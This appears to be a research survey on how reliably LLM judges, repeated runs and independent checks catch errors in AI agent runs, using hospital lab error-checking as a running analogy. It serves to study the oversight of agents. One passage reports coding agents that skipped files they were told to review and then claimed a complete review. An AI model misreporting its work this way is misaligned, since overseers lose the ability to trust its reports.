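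In practice, a judge often gets more than the final reply but less than the complete log. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same runs in full and in three reduced forms. One form replaced several operations with a single summarised action, another hid the work of a helper agent, and the third removed older history. Of the verdicts that were correct on the full run, 31 per cent were no longer correct with each of the first two forms, and 20 per cent with the third. Restoring the missing details made 85.5 per cent of these verdicts correct again.

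Some of the lost verdicts may have been correct only by luck. The count also includes cases in which the judge gave no usable verdict, which happened more often when it had to identify its evidence first. Declining to answer may be the right response once the evidence is gone. Removing older history caused a smaller loss, but this isn't reassuring about early errors, because they would be in that older history.

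### If one run in 20 is faulty

Three-quarters of the support-desk runs contained a fault, far more than a company would normally expect. Mohammadi therefore calculated the positive predictive value (PPV) assuming that 5 per cent of runs are faulty.

| Judge | Faults flagged | Clean runs flagged | PPV at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| Step-checking | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 84% | 1% | 82% |
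| Smaller model | 99% | 100% | 5% |

The 100 per cent figure is uncertain. With no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent (the upper end of the 95 per cent interval), which would reduce the PPV to 55 per cent. By the same calculation, it would take about 735 clean runs without a false alarm to show that at least 90 per cent of alarms are real. Ghafouri estimates that the best clinical judge would have a PPV of 63 per cent if 5 per cent of runs were faulty.

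### Stronger judges

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 472 pairs of runs and reports from research agents. Each pair had a clean version and a copy into which a language model had inserted one error, and two people checked every pair. The judges scored each version separately and were right if the clean one got the higher score. The best judge for each kind of error was right in 46 per cent of pairs with a reasoning error, 55 per cent with a tool-use error and 48 per cent with an error in the report.

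A tie counted as a failure, and a judge that gives most runs the same score will have many ties, so these poor results don't mean that the judges were guessing. When the judges scored single steps instead of whole runs, success on reasoning errors rose from 37 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 24 to 55 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison does not count the extra false alarms from checking every step.

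In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used newer judges and mistakes that agents had made themselves. The main test covered 35 versions of a coding agent, all of which had tried to fix the same 250 software problems. The software's own tests determined which fixes worked. The judges read only the problem and the proposed fix. The table gives the median across the 35 versions.

| Judge | Failed fixes flagged | Working fixes flagged |
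|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 60% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 13% |

The gap between the two rates is about 38 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol and 21 to 25 for the others. This gap measures something similar to paired discrimination, but not the same thing, because no failed fix had a clean parent. Even the newest of these judges accepted two in five failed fixes.

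On the same problems, the judges also accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern with eight versions of another coding agent. A judge tested on today's agent may therefore miss more of the errors made by a better replacement agent. Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on the previous version of the agent raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

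### When the clean label is wrong

In Li's tests on customer-service runs, the judges read the company's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls. One judge reversed the ranking of two agents whose success rates differed by nine percentage points, because it penalised a procedural habit that did not count towards the official score. By that score the penalties were false alarms, but some may have been for real faults that the score could not capture because they did not change the outcome.

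*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a similar problem with answers based on retrieved documents. Human reviewers checked 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that did not contain the planted error, and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found another real error, two cases had wrong labels, and one was unclear.

An unrelated error in a real run can also lower the judge's paired discrimination score. If the judge flags the clean parent because of that error, it will probably flag the faulty copy too, and the pair adds nothing to the score even if the judge also detected the planted fault. Mohammadi's scripted runs avoid this problem, but they all follow the same short routine.

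### Do planted faults resemble real mistakes?

Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 support-desk cases itself. A rule checker found 13 faulty runs, and the agent had stopped early in all of them. The checker could not detect two of the six types of planted error, so the agent may have made errors of those two types too.

The same model then judged these runs. When it checked each step, it flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a solution. The step-checking judge had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops, which ended with a message that the agent would get back to the customer. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47.

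The difference between the two flag rates is therefore about 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge. Thirteen failures are too few to tell which judge is better, especially as the same model was both agent and judge. But the large advantage of checking each step did not appear in these runs.

Early stops were also common in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). Eleven of 30 runs without planted faults failed, and in seven of these the agent stopped without finishing or reporting a problem. A five-line program that checked for completion caught all seven and raised no false alarms. If most real failures are of this kind, a score averaged over equal numbers of six kinds of planted fault poorly predicts how a judge will perform.

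Real mistakes can be easier to find than planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults in data-processing systems with ten real incidents. The two sets shared no family of faults. Although the real incidents mostly came from wrongly specified logic that produced no error message, GPT-5 identified the cause in 70 per cent of attempts on them, against 43 per cent on the planted faults. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, but with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six.

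Planted faults can also leave accidental clues. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) require a planted fault to match a documented kind of failure and to be confirmed as real by people. The fault's label must not depend on any detector, the faulty runs must otherwise resemble clean ones, and no simple program may be able to find the fault from traces of the editing. Their first set failed the last test because the edits left links between steps that never occur in real runs, and a program that looked only for such links found every fault. For their second set, they changed values in real customer-service runs, but they did not have enough evidence to show that it met all the conditions.

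The support desk has a similar weakness. A rule that required the script's exact sequence of steps caught all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy, with no false alarms on the clean runs. On the model's own runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the checker had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated a case twice or without checking eligibility. A judge's false-alarm rate on identical scripted runs may likewise be lower than its rate on the model's own runs.

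Tests with a single edit also leave out most of what happens after an early error. In *Time to REFLECT*, the steps around an inserted error stay as they were. If someone edited a correct version of the council's run like this, step 3 would record €4.16 million, but the later steps would still use €5.2 million and arrive at €100. A judge could notice that mismatch, which the real run did not contain. The edited run would also lack the later signs of a real error, such as the agent explaining away the minutes at step 14. A more realistic test would change step 3 and let the agent continue. The agent might correct the mistake, though, so researchers would have to check each new run before labelling it a failure.

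## Repeating the work from an independent starting point

A judge has only the record of the run. Another way to check a result is to repeat the work and compare the results, but this helps only if the second attempt starts before the error. If staff retest the tube mislabelled as Mr Jansen's, they will get Mrs Okafor's potassium level again, because the tube contains her blood.

### Measuring the same tube twice

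When a test result is so abnormal that the patient may be in danger, many laboratories measure the sample again before they call the doctor. Niu, Yan and colleagues (2013), in *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values*, compared both results for 601 such critical values of potassium, sodium, calcium and glucose at a hospital in Jinan, China. In 24 cases (4.0 per cent), the results differed by more than the College of American Pathologists allows. These included 12 of the 29 results outside the range that the analyser can measure directly, and 12 of the other 572 (2.1 per cent). *To Repeat or Not to Repeat*, which uses data from 2018, reports lower rates of 0.92 per cent for 3,800 repeats within the measuring range and 15.38 per cent for those outside it.

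Eleven of the 12 large differences outside the range in Jinan were very high glucose results from samples that staff had diluted before repeating the measurement. One result rose from 70.7 to 96.3 millimoles per litre. So the repeat was most useful where staff changed the method. Repeats also take time. *An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices* (Deetz, Nolan and Scott, 2012) covered 25,553 repeated results and, according to Niu and colleagues, found median delays of 5 to 17 minutes, depending on the test.

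None of these figures measures how often a result belongs to the right patient. If a ward had put the wrong name on every tube, the repeats would have agreed just as well.

### Taking a new sample

A second blood sample can expose a mislabelled tube. Canadian and American standards require a second sample to confirm a patient's blood group before a transfusion, unless staff identified the patient electronically. *Implementation of a blood bank generated tube for second blood group determination* (Obaidallah, Downie and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Toronto hospital applies this rule. If the patient has no earlier blood group on file, the blood bank issues only group O red cells until a second sample confirms the first.

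The paper quotes an estimate that the risk of issuing the wrong blood falls from 1 in 630 with one sample to 1 in 396,000 with two independent samples. The second figure is the first squared, which is valid only if a mix-up in one sample doesn't make a mix-up in the other more likely.

Staff can break this assumption by filling both tubes at once and holding one back. In the British transfusion-safety scheme's report for 2022, Bolton-Maggs, Molloy and Carter-Graham cite a survey on this. Of 209 emergency doctors, 136 (65 per cent) had taken both samples together and labelled them with different times, and 52 did so routinely. If staff draw a share r of pairs together, and a mix-up then affects both tubes, the chance that both are wrong is

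r/630 + (1 − r)/630²

If r is 1 per cent, this risk is about 1 in 54,000, seven times the risk with fully independent samples. If r is 10 per cent, it is about 1 in 6,200.

In 2010, the Toronto blood bank received both samples at the same time 16 times. Since 2011 it has required a special tube for the second sample if the first is less than a day old, and only the blood bank supplies that tube. The change cost about 790 Canadian dollars a year and caused no reported delays. From 2005 to 2020, the hospital found about one mix-up per 1,330 samples, with no significant change after the new tube arrived. But only 869 samples needed the second check in 2018. At the hospital's usual rate, fewer than one of these a year would have been a mix-up, so the totals could hardly have shown an effect.

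The British figures show more about what second samples catch. In 2022, hospitals with a two-sample rule reported 826 mix-ups, and the rule exposed 317 of them (38 per cent). In 110 cases the second sample was the wrong one. In a case from the British scheme's report for 2024, both samples were wrong. A doctor labelled the first sample with another patient's details, away from the bedside, and then asked a nurse to label the second. Both samples were group AB, so they matched. The laboratory noticed the error because an older record for the named patient gave group O.

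### The share of errors that no re-check can reach

Suppose a share c of all errors comes from a cause that lies before the starting point of every re-check. The re-checks inherit those errors and miss them all. If each of k re-checks misses any other error with probability q, independently of the rest, the undetected share is

c + (1 − c)qᵏ

The table shows this share for q = 0.3.

| Re-checks | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 |
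|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 27% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 20% |

The share never falls below c. Two re-checks with c at 0.05 do better than any number with c at 0.2, so after the first re-check or two, starting further back is usually better than adding another. c could be very high when re-measuring a tube. In the 2006 Padua count, 62 per cent of errors were pre-analytical, and many of those would already have been in the tube.

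The formula also underestimates how many of the remaining errors survive re-checking, because some are hard for every checker to catch. If q is 0.1 for half of the remaining errors and 0.5 for the other half, the average is still 0.3, but two re-checks leave 13 per cent of them instead of 9.

### Four ways to repeat an agent's work

An agent's work allows four kinds of repetition, which differ in how much they take over from the first run.

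| Repetition | What it takes over | Likely effect on the council's €4.16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | Everything, including the remark about bridges | Confirms it |
| Second model, same notes | The notes | Confirms it, since the division is correct |
| Fresh run from the request | The question and the accounts file | Reads the same mislabelled column |
| Direct look at a separate source | The question | The minutes contradict it |

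The order depends partly on the error. If the headings had been in order and the agent had picked the wrong column by accident, a fresh run would probably have picked the right one.

### Asking the same model again

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, describes a 2024 finding that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that attempts to do so sometimes made their answers worse. Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found clear gains both with and without outside sources, but those with outside sources were more stable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that a gain from outside feedback, such as search results or a software test, doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

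Part of the difficulty is that models often fail to correct errors in their own text that they can correct in other text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors to models either as their own output or as someone else's, and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent across fourteen open models without extended reasoning. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Several reasoning models most often begin with such a word unprompted, so newer agents may have less of a problem. But reconsidering gives a model no new information, so the council's agent could have redone its division perfectly and still kept the wrong total.

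A model in a fresh session doesn't see the earlier reasoning. Song put five errors into each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review the pieces.

| Review | Errors found | Findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Twice, in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Once, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |

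Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single self-review. Song originally reported a clear advantage over the single self-review as well, but withdrew that claim after excluding one run with unreliable records. The test may understate the value of a fresh start, because the errors were inserted rather than produced by the model's own reasoning, and the model had no explanation for them in its context.

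An agent may also claim to have re-checked its work when it has not. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

### A second model with the same evidence

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested whether a second check helps more when it uses a different model or different evidence. An agent proposed an action, such as changing the structure of a database, that was safe only under certain conditions. Two checks then had to approve it. The first always used the same small model and a source with the same data feed as the agent's. The second used either the first check's model or a different one, with either the first check's source or a separately maintained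 copy of the data. In many scenarios, the shared data were out of date.

When two different models read the shared source, both approved 62.9 per cent of the unsafe proposals. When the second model read the separate copy, the share fell to 22.9 per cent. Across all four combinations, changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11.3.

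With the shared source, the two models mostly approved the same unsafe proposals. On its own, the first model approved 75.0 per cent of them and the second 63.6 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both models would have approved about 48 per cent (0.750 × 0.636). Both actually approved 62.9 per cent, so the first model approved almost every unsafe proposal that the second did. With the separate copy, the same calculation gives 19 per cent, fairly close to the actual 22.9 per cent.

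The safer combination also raised many false alarms, since the second model rejected 62.8 per cent of safe proposals when it read the separate copy. When the researchers repeated the comparison on questions about financial documents, a separate source showed no advantage with these small models. The result is strong evidence about out-of-date data but weaker evidence about other errors.

Checks that look independent can share a mistake, as a case from satellite tracking shows. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that counted the objects listed as still in orbit by only one of two public catalogues. Two programs, built on different technology, both gave 932, but the correct number was about 220. Both programs used the same list of status codes, under which any unlisted code counted as "in orbit". For example, one catalogue ended its record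 of the Gemini 8 spacecraft at its docking in space, while the other recorded its landing, so both programs wrongly counted the spacecraft as a disagreement.

Rovai then showed three models the existing code and asked for an independent check. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 gave the same wrong count. Even when the prompt included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 programs gave that wrong count.

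### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different developers also tend to make the same errors when they have no notes in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the error of their average has variance

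σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

For three models with r at 0.77, the variance of the average is 0.85σ², only 15 per cent less than for one model. For three people with r at 0.2, it would be 53 per cent less than for one person.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The weaker models must account for some of that shortfall, since all votes counted equally.

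The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or architecture. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a related finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do. A plausible reason is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes, and any similar model would make and overlook the errors that remain.

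### Separate programs from one specification

A fresh run discards the earlier notes and reasoning but keeps the request. Software engineers tested a similar idea long before language models existed. They hoped that if several people wrote the same program separately, a majority vote among the programs would correct each one's errors. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate. Every program passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

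In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs had the same fault. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a much smaller circle is enough when the points form a long, flat triangle.

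Voting still reduced failures: a single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. However, one very poor program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which would be 173 without it. Voting was therefore good at overruling an unusual program, but it could not correct the error when two of the three programs had used the wrong circle.

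### When fresh runs disagree

Disagreement between fresh runs can warn of errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 research questions ten times each by searching a fixed set of documents. Models were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time when their ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41 to 65 per cent when the runs followed four or more. Much of this difference arises because hard questions cause both errors and disagreement, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the difference disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. Disagreement can still be a useful warning, because users don't know in advance which questions are hard.

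For GPT-5, Mehta's figures allow an estimate of c. A single run was wrong on 20.4 per cent of questions. Three runs gave the same wrong answer on 6.6 per cent, so when one run was wrong, two more runs repeated its answer about 32 per cent of the time. With five runs, the wrong answer survived about 23 per cent of the time. Putting k = 2 and k = 4 into the formula gives

c ≈ 0.22 and q ≈ 0.37

On these figures, even requiring all 20 runs to agree would leave about a fifth of GPT-5's errors undetected. Two measurements are just enough to calculate two unknowns, so they don't test the formula. The true c may also be lower, because some of the answers Mehta's scoring rejected were correct but worded differently.

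Flagging an answer whenever three runs did not all agree would catch 68 per cent of GPT-5's errors, but it would also flag 39 per cent of its correct answers. About 31 per cent of the flagged answers would be wrong. Taking the most common answer among three runs improved accuracy by at most two points for any model, and voting also failed to help the support-desk judge. Disagreement is therefore more useful for deciding which results a person should check than for choosing the right answer.

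Disagreement between runs is a useful warning when the agent is guessing or when a chance choice, such as its first search, causes the mistake, but not when the task leads every run to the same mistake. If the council had written "in 2024" but meant the financial year, every run would probably use the calendar year, and they would all agree on a wrong answer. Questions on which a model's runs behaved consistently accounted for 61 per cent of Claude's errors, compared with 25 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's.

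*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same problem in software. An agent that misunderstands the requirements will write tests that confirm its misunderstanding. A second agent can help if it writes tests from the original requirements without seeing the first agent's code or explanations. But two agents running the same model may still read an ambiguous sentence the same way. The person who wrote the request can settle its meaning, so asking them is a more independent check than another run.

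### Going back to the source

The team discovered the errors in the satellite count when they read one catalogue's definitions of its codes. Their first correction reduced the count from 932 to 261, but it was also wrong because it treated every exploded or collided object as destroyed. A satellite can survive a collision, and the catalogue may continue an exploded object's record as a piece of debris. Rovai found this mistake by checking each object's full history, in a file that the programs had never read, and arrived at 220. People can misread a source even when they look at it directly, so checking a second source with different information is more useful than rereading the first.

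The environment can also return a wrong value. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent.

A correct observation can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a real database, having another program change the data between the last check and the agent's action. Votes by two models could not prevent the unsafe actions, whichever source the models had read. The researchers then had the database recheck all the conditions in the same transaction that carried out the agent's action, so that nothing could alter the data in between. With this check, they recorded no unsafe action in 216 trials.

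## Finding the first wrong step in a failed run

To find the first wrong step in a failed agent run by hand, someone has to read the log. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Zhang and colleagues' Who&When benchmark, or about 27 minutes per run. Zhang and colleagues set out to automate this work, which researchers now call failure attribution.

### Which step is the right answer?

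Methods differ in which step they look for. Zhang's group looks for the decisive step, whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake. Chen's group, which compared full and partial logs, labelled the earliest step after which failure was inevitable.

In the council's run, the first mistake is step 8 and the decisive step is step 14. The third target, the step where failure became inevitable, is harder to place. Strictly speaking, it is step 25, when the agent delivered the report, because the agent could have reopened the accounts until then. An annotator would more likely choose step 14, where the agent dismissed the only contradicting evidence it found.

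The choice matters because failed runs contain many mistakes that do no lasting harm. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three students marked every mistake in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or 7.6 per run, but only one per run was decisive. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 205 (62 per cent), 104 lasted until the end, and 22 were never corrected but affected nothing. A perfect detector of mistakes would therefore leave seven or eight candidates per run, and the earliest would often be one the agent later repaired.

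### Who&When in 2025 and now

The logs in Who&When come from 127 systems. CaptainAgent assembled 126 of them, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other is Magentic-One, whose runs have up to 130. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive step:

- It reads the whole log at once and names a step.
- It reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers wrong.
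- It decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

Reading step by step worked best, with an average accuracy of 14.2 per cent across four tests, which covered both kinds of system with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would have averaged 11.6 per cent, and reading the whole log averaged only 8.7 per cent.

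Both of the other methods have a weakness that grows with the length of the log. Suppose a judge recognises the decisive step with probability s and wrongly flags each earlier step with probability f. If it stops at the first flag, it names a decisive step at position t with probability

s × (1 − f)ᵗ⁻¹

With s at 0.8 and f at 0.05, this probability is 65 per cent for step 5, 30 per cent for step 20 and 6 per cent for step 50. For a log of 128 steps, the halving search needs seven correct answers in a row, which happens 21 per cent of the time if each answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. In the actual test, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero on the longest logs.

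Step-by-step reading also used the most tokens (pieces of text), about 88,000 per Magentic-One run, compared with 35,000 for halving and 17,000 for reading everything at once. Reading everything at once was the best at finding the error's approximate location, coming within five steps of the label in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent for step-by-step reading.

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. Qi and colleagues gave several of them the log and asked for the first wrong step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table compares both groups' results with the 2025 scores for step-by-step reading.

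| Model | Tested by | Right step, CaptainAgent | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Zhang and colleagues | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qi and colleagues | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 50.8% | 35.7% |

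The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with samples of 63 and 28 runs. The 39.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 would then be 11 of 28 runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 24 to 58 per cent, so the ranking of the newest models is unreliable. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but some of it could come from training data, because the benchmark has been public since 2025.

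No method should be expected to reach 100 per cent, because the annotators overlooked crashes in some runs and some logs don't contain enough evidence to identify the step. In 2025, all three methods matched the annotators in attributing the most failures to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the methods are more useful for finding patterns across many runs than for diagnosing single ones. But many of the runs labelled as that agent's failures actually ended in a crash, so the methods and the annotators may have made the same mistake.

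### Six judges on longer runs

Rahman and colleagues made a harder test, TRAVERSE, from the runs they had labelled. It contains 1,423 runs, 885 with a marked first mistake and 538 without one. The prompt doesn't include whether a run failed, so the judge must also decide whether there is a mistake.

The first three numeric columns show how often each judge named the right step in runs with a mistake. The last two show how many software runs each judge flagged. The figures for correct runs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

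| Judge | Right step, software | Right step, terminal | Right step, biology | Faulty software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% | 66% | 39% |
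| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% | 74% | 55% |

On software and terminal tasks, every judge identified the right step in fewer than a third of the runs. Human annotators agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73, which suggests that much better results are possible. The higher scores on biological data come from 38 runs, which averaged only 12 steps. The annotators of those runs also saw suggestions from a language model. They were told to check every step independently, but the suggestions may still have brought their labels closer to the answers models tend to give.

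Opus 4.6 came last on software mainly because it seldom reported a mistake. When it did flag a faulty run, it named the right step 23 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27 per cent. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 per cent.

The judges tested by Rahman and colleagues were at best slightly better at detecting mistakes than a rule that flags every run. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, based on F1 scores of up to 88.2 per cent for terminal tasks. But three-quarters of those runs contained a mistake, so flagging every run would score 85.7 per cent. On software tasks, flagging every run would score 67.5 per cent, and only GPT-5.5 did better, at 69.9 per cent.

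The best judges still came within three steps of the first mistake in 49 per cent of software runs and 54 per cent of terminal runs. A developer who read only the step a judge picked and the three on either side, about a quarter of an average run, would find the first mistake about half the time.

### Accuracy falls with length

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on shorter runs. Experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. After a wrong step, they also labelled as wrong every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. This rule makes the labels more consistent, but a step labelled wrong can still have been reasonable given what came before.

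The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, found the first wrong step in 65.8 per cent of runs. This figure isn't comparable with the TRAVERSE scores because it also counts runs in which neither the model nor the experts found an error.

Fan and colleagues then looked only at the longest quarter of runs in each dataset. Accuracy on the first wrong step fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy over all steps fell less, by 4 to 13 points, so a judge that labels most steps of a long run correctly can still miss the first wrong one.

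Longer runs often involve harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause. But length should still matter, because a longer log has more steps to choose from and, as Qi and colleagues found, more mistakes that look like the source of the failure. In their tests, the accuracy of every method except their own fell from 35–50 per cent on short runs to less than 15 per cent on the longest ones.

### Do models recognise more than they report?

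When a model fails to name the right step, it may not have detected the error, or its answer may not use everything it detected. Zheng and colleagues investigated this with seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. As each model read a log, they recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to pick out the labelled step from these numbers.

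The table shows how often each approach found the right step for four of the models.

| Model | Runs | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | CaptainAgent | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| | Magentic-One | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 7B | CaptainAgent | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| | Magentic-One | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3B | CaptainAgent | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
| | Magentic-One | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
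| Gemma 4B | CaptainAgent | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| | Magentic-One | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The last column is for grafting, a method meant to get this information into the model's own answer. A model contains many attention heads, which determine what earlier text it draws on. Zheng and colleagues looked for heads that gave most weight to the labelled step, and for other heads that contributed most to the step number in the answer. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and adds a signal for the winning step to the second. It needs labelled runs to choose the first group, but no label for the run being diagnosed.

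The improvement from grafting is better evidence than the probe's score that the models had information their answers didn't use. The score is harder to interpret because the probe was trained on labels from the same benchmark, and those labels follow patterns that have little to do with understanding an error. For example, the annotators chose the earliest step when several qualified, and they often blamed the web-browsing agent. A classifier given only each step's position and agent would show how much of the score comes from such patterns. The researchers also trained probes at two places in every layer of each model. If they chose which probe to report by its performance on the test runs, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

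In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states distinguish the step that caused a failure from other steps only to a limited degree, so they trained another model to bring out the difference. The two studies are compatible, since even the best probe was wrong on more than half of the short runs.

Neither study shows what a model relies on when it names the wrong step. Zhu and Pu's experiment with planted references suggests that models often rely on the visible symptom, at least when the log omits the earlier decisions. It is also unclear whether large models leave as much information unused. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, given only a prompt, did slightly better on the CaptainAgent runs than the best of these probes.

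### Training a small model on step labels

Rahman and colleagues used their labels to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier based on an open Qwen model. They first gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct label for every step in 2,416 runs and had it write explanations for the runs. They then trained Scout to reproduce the explanations and verdicts for 1,904 of these runs. In a second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

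The reward has to account for most steps being correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that an analysis labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. The table compares the average of these two recalls with their product for an invented run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones.

| Analysis | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
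| Calls every step wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags a tenth of steps at random | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Finds 2 wrong steps, flags 3 correct ones | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, an analysis earns half the maximum without finding anything. The product is high only if the analysis catches wrong steps and leaves correct ones alone. For a run with a mistake, the full reward is

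r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if the analysis says that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. Without the second term, all four analyses would score zero whenever none of them caught a real mistake, and there would be nothing to learn from the comparison. For a run without a mistake, the product is undefined, so the analysis earns the 0.7 only by labelling every step correct.

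Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than much larger models on 258 runs outside its training data. It was also more accurate than those models on the biological tasks, although it was trained only on software and terminal runs.

They then used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded in 90.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 81.8 per cent for a single attempt and 84.3 per cent when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The gains were smaller on software repair (from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent) and biological data (from 50.1 to 53.2 per cent). Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini there is about five tasks. Scout's training runs came from the same families of benchmarks, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the tasks.

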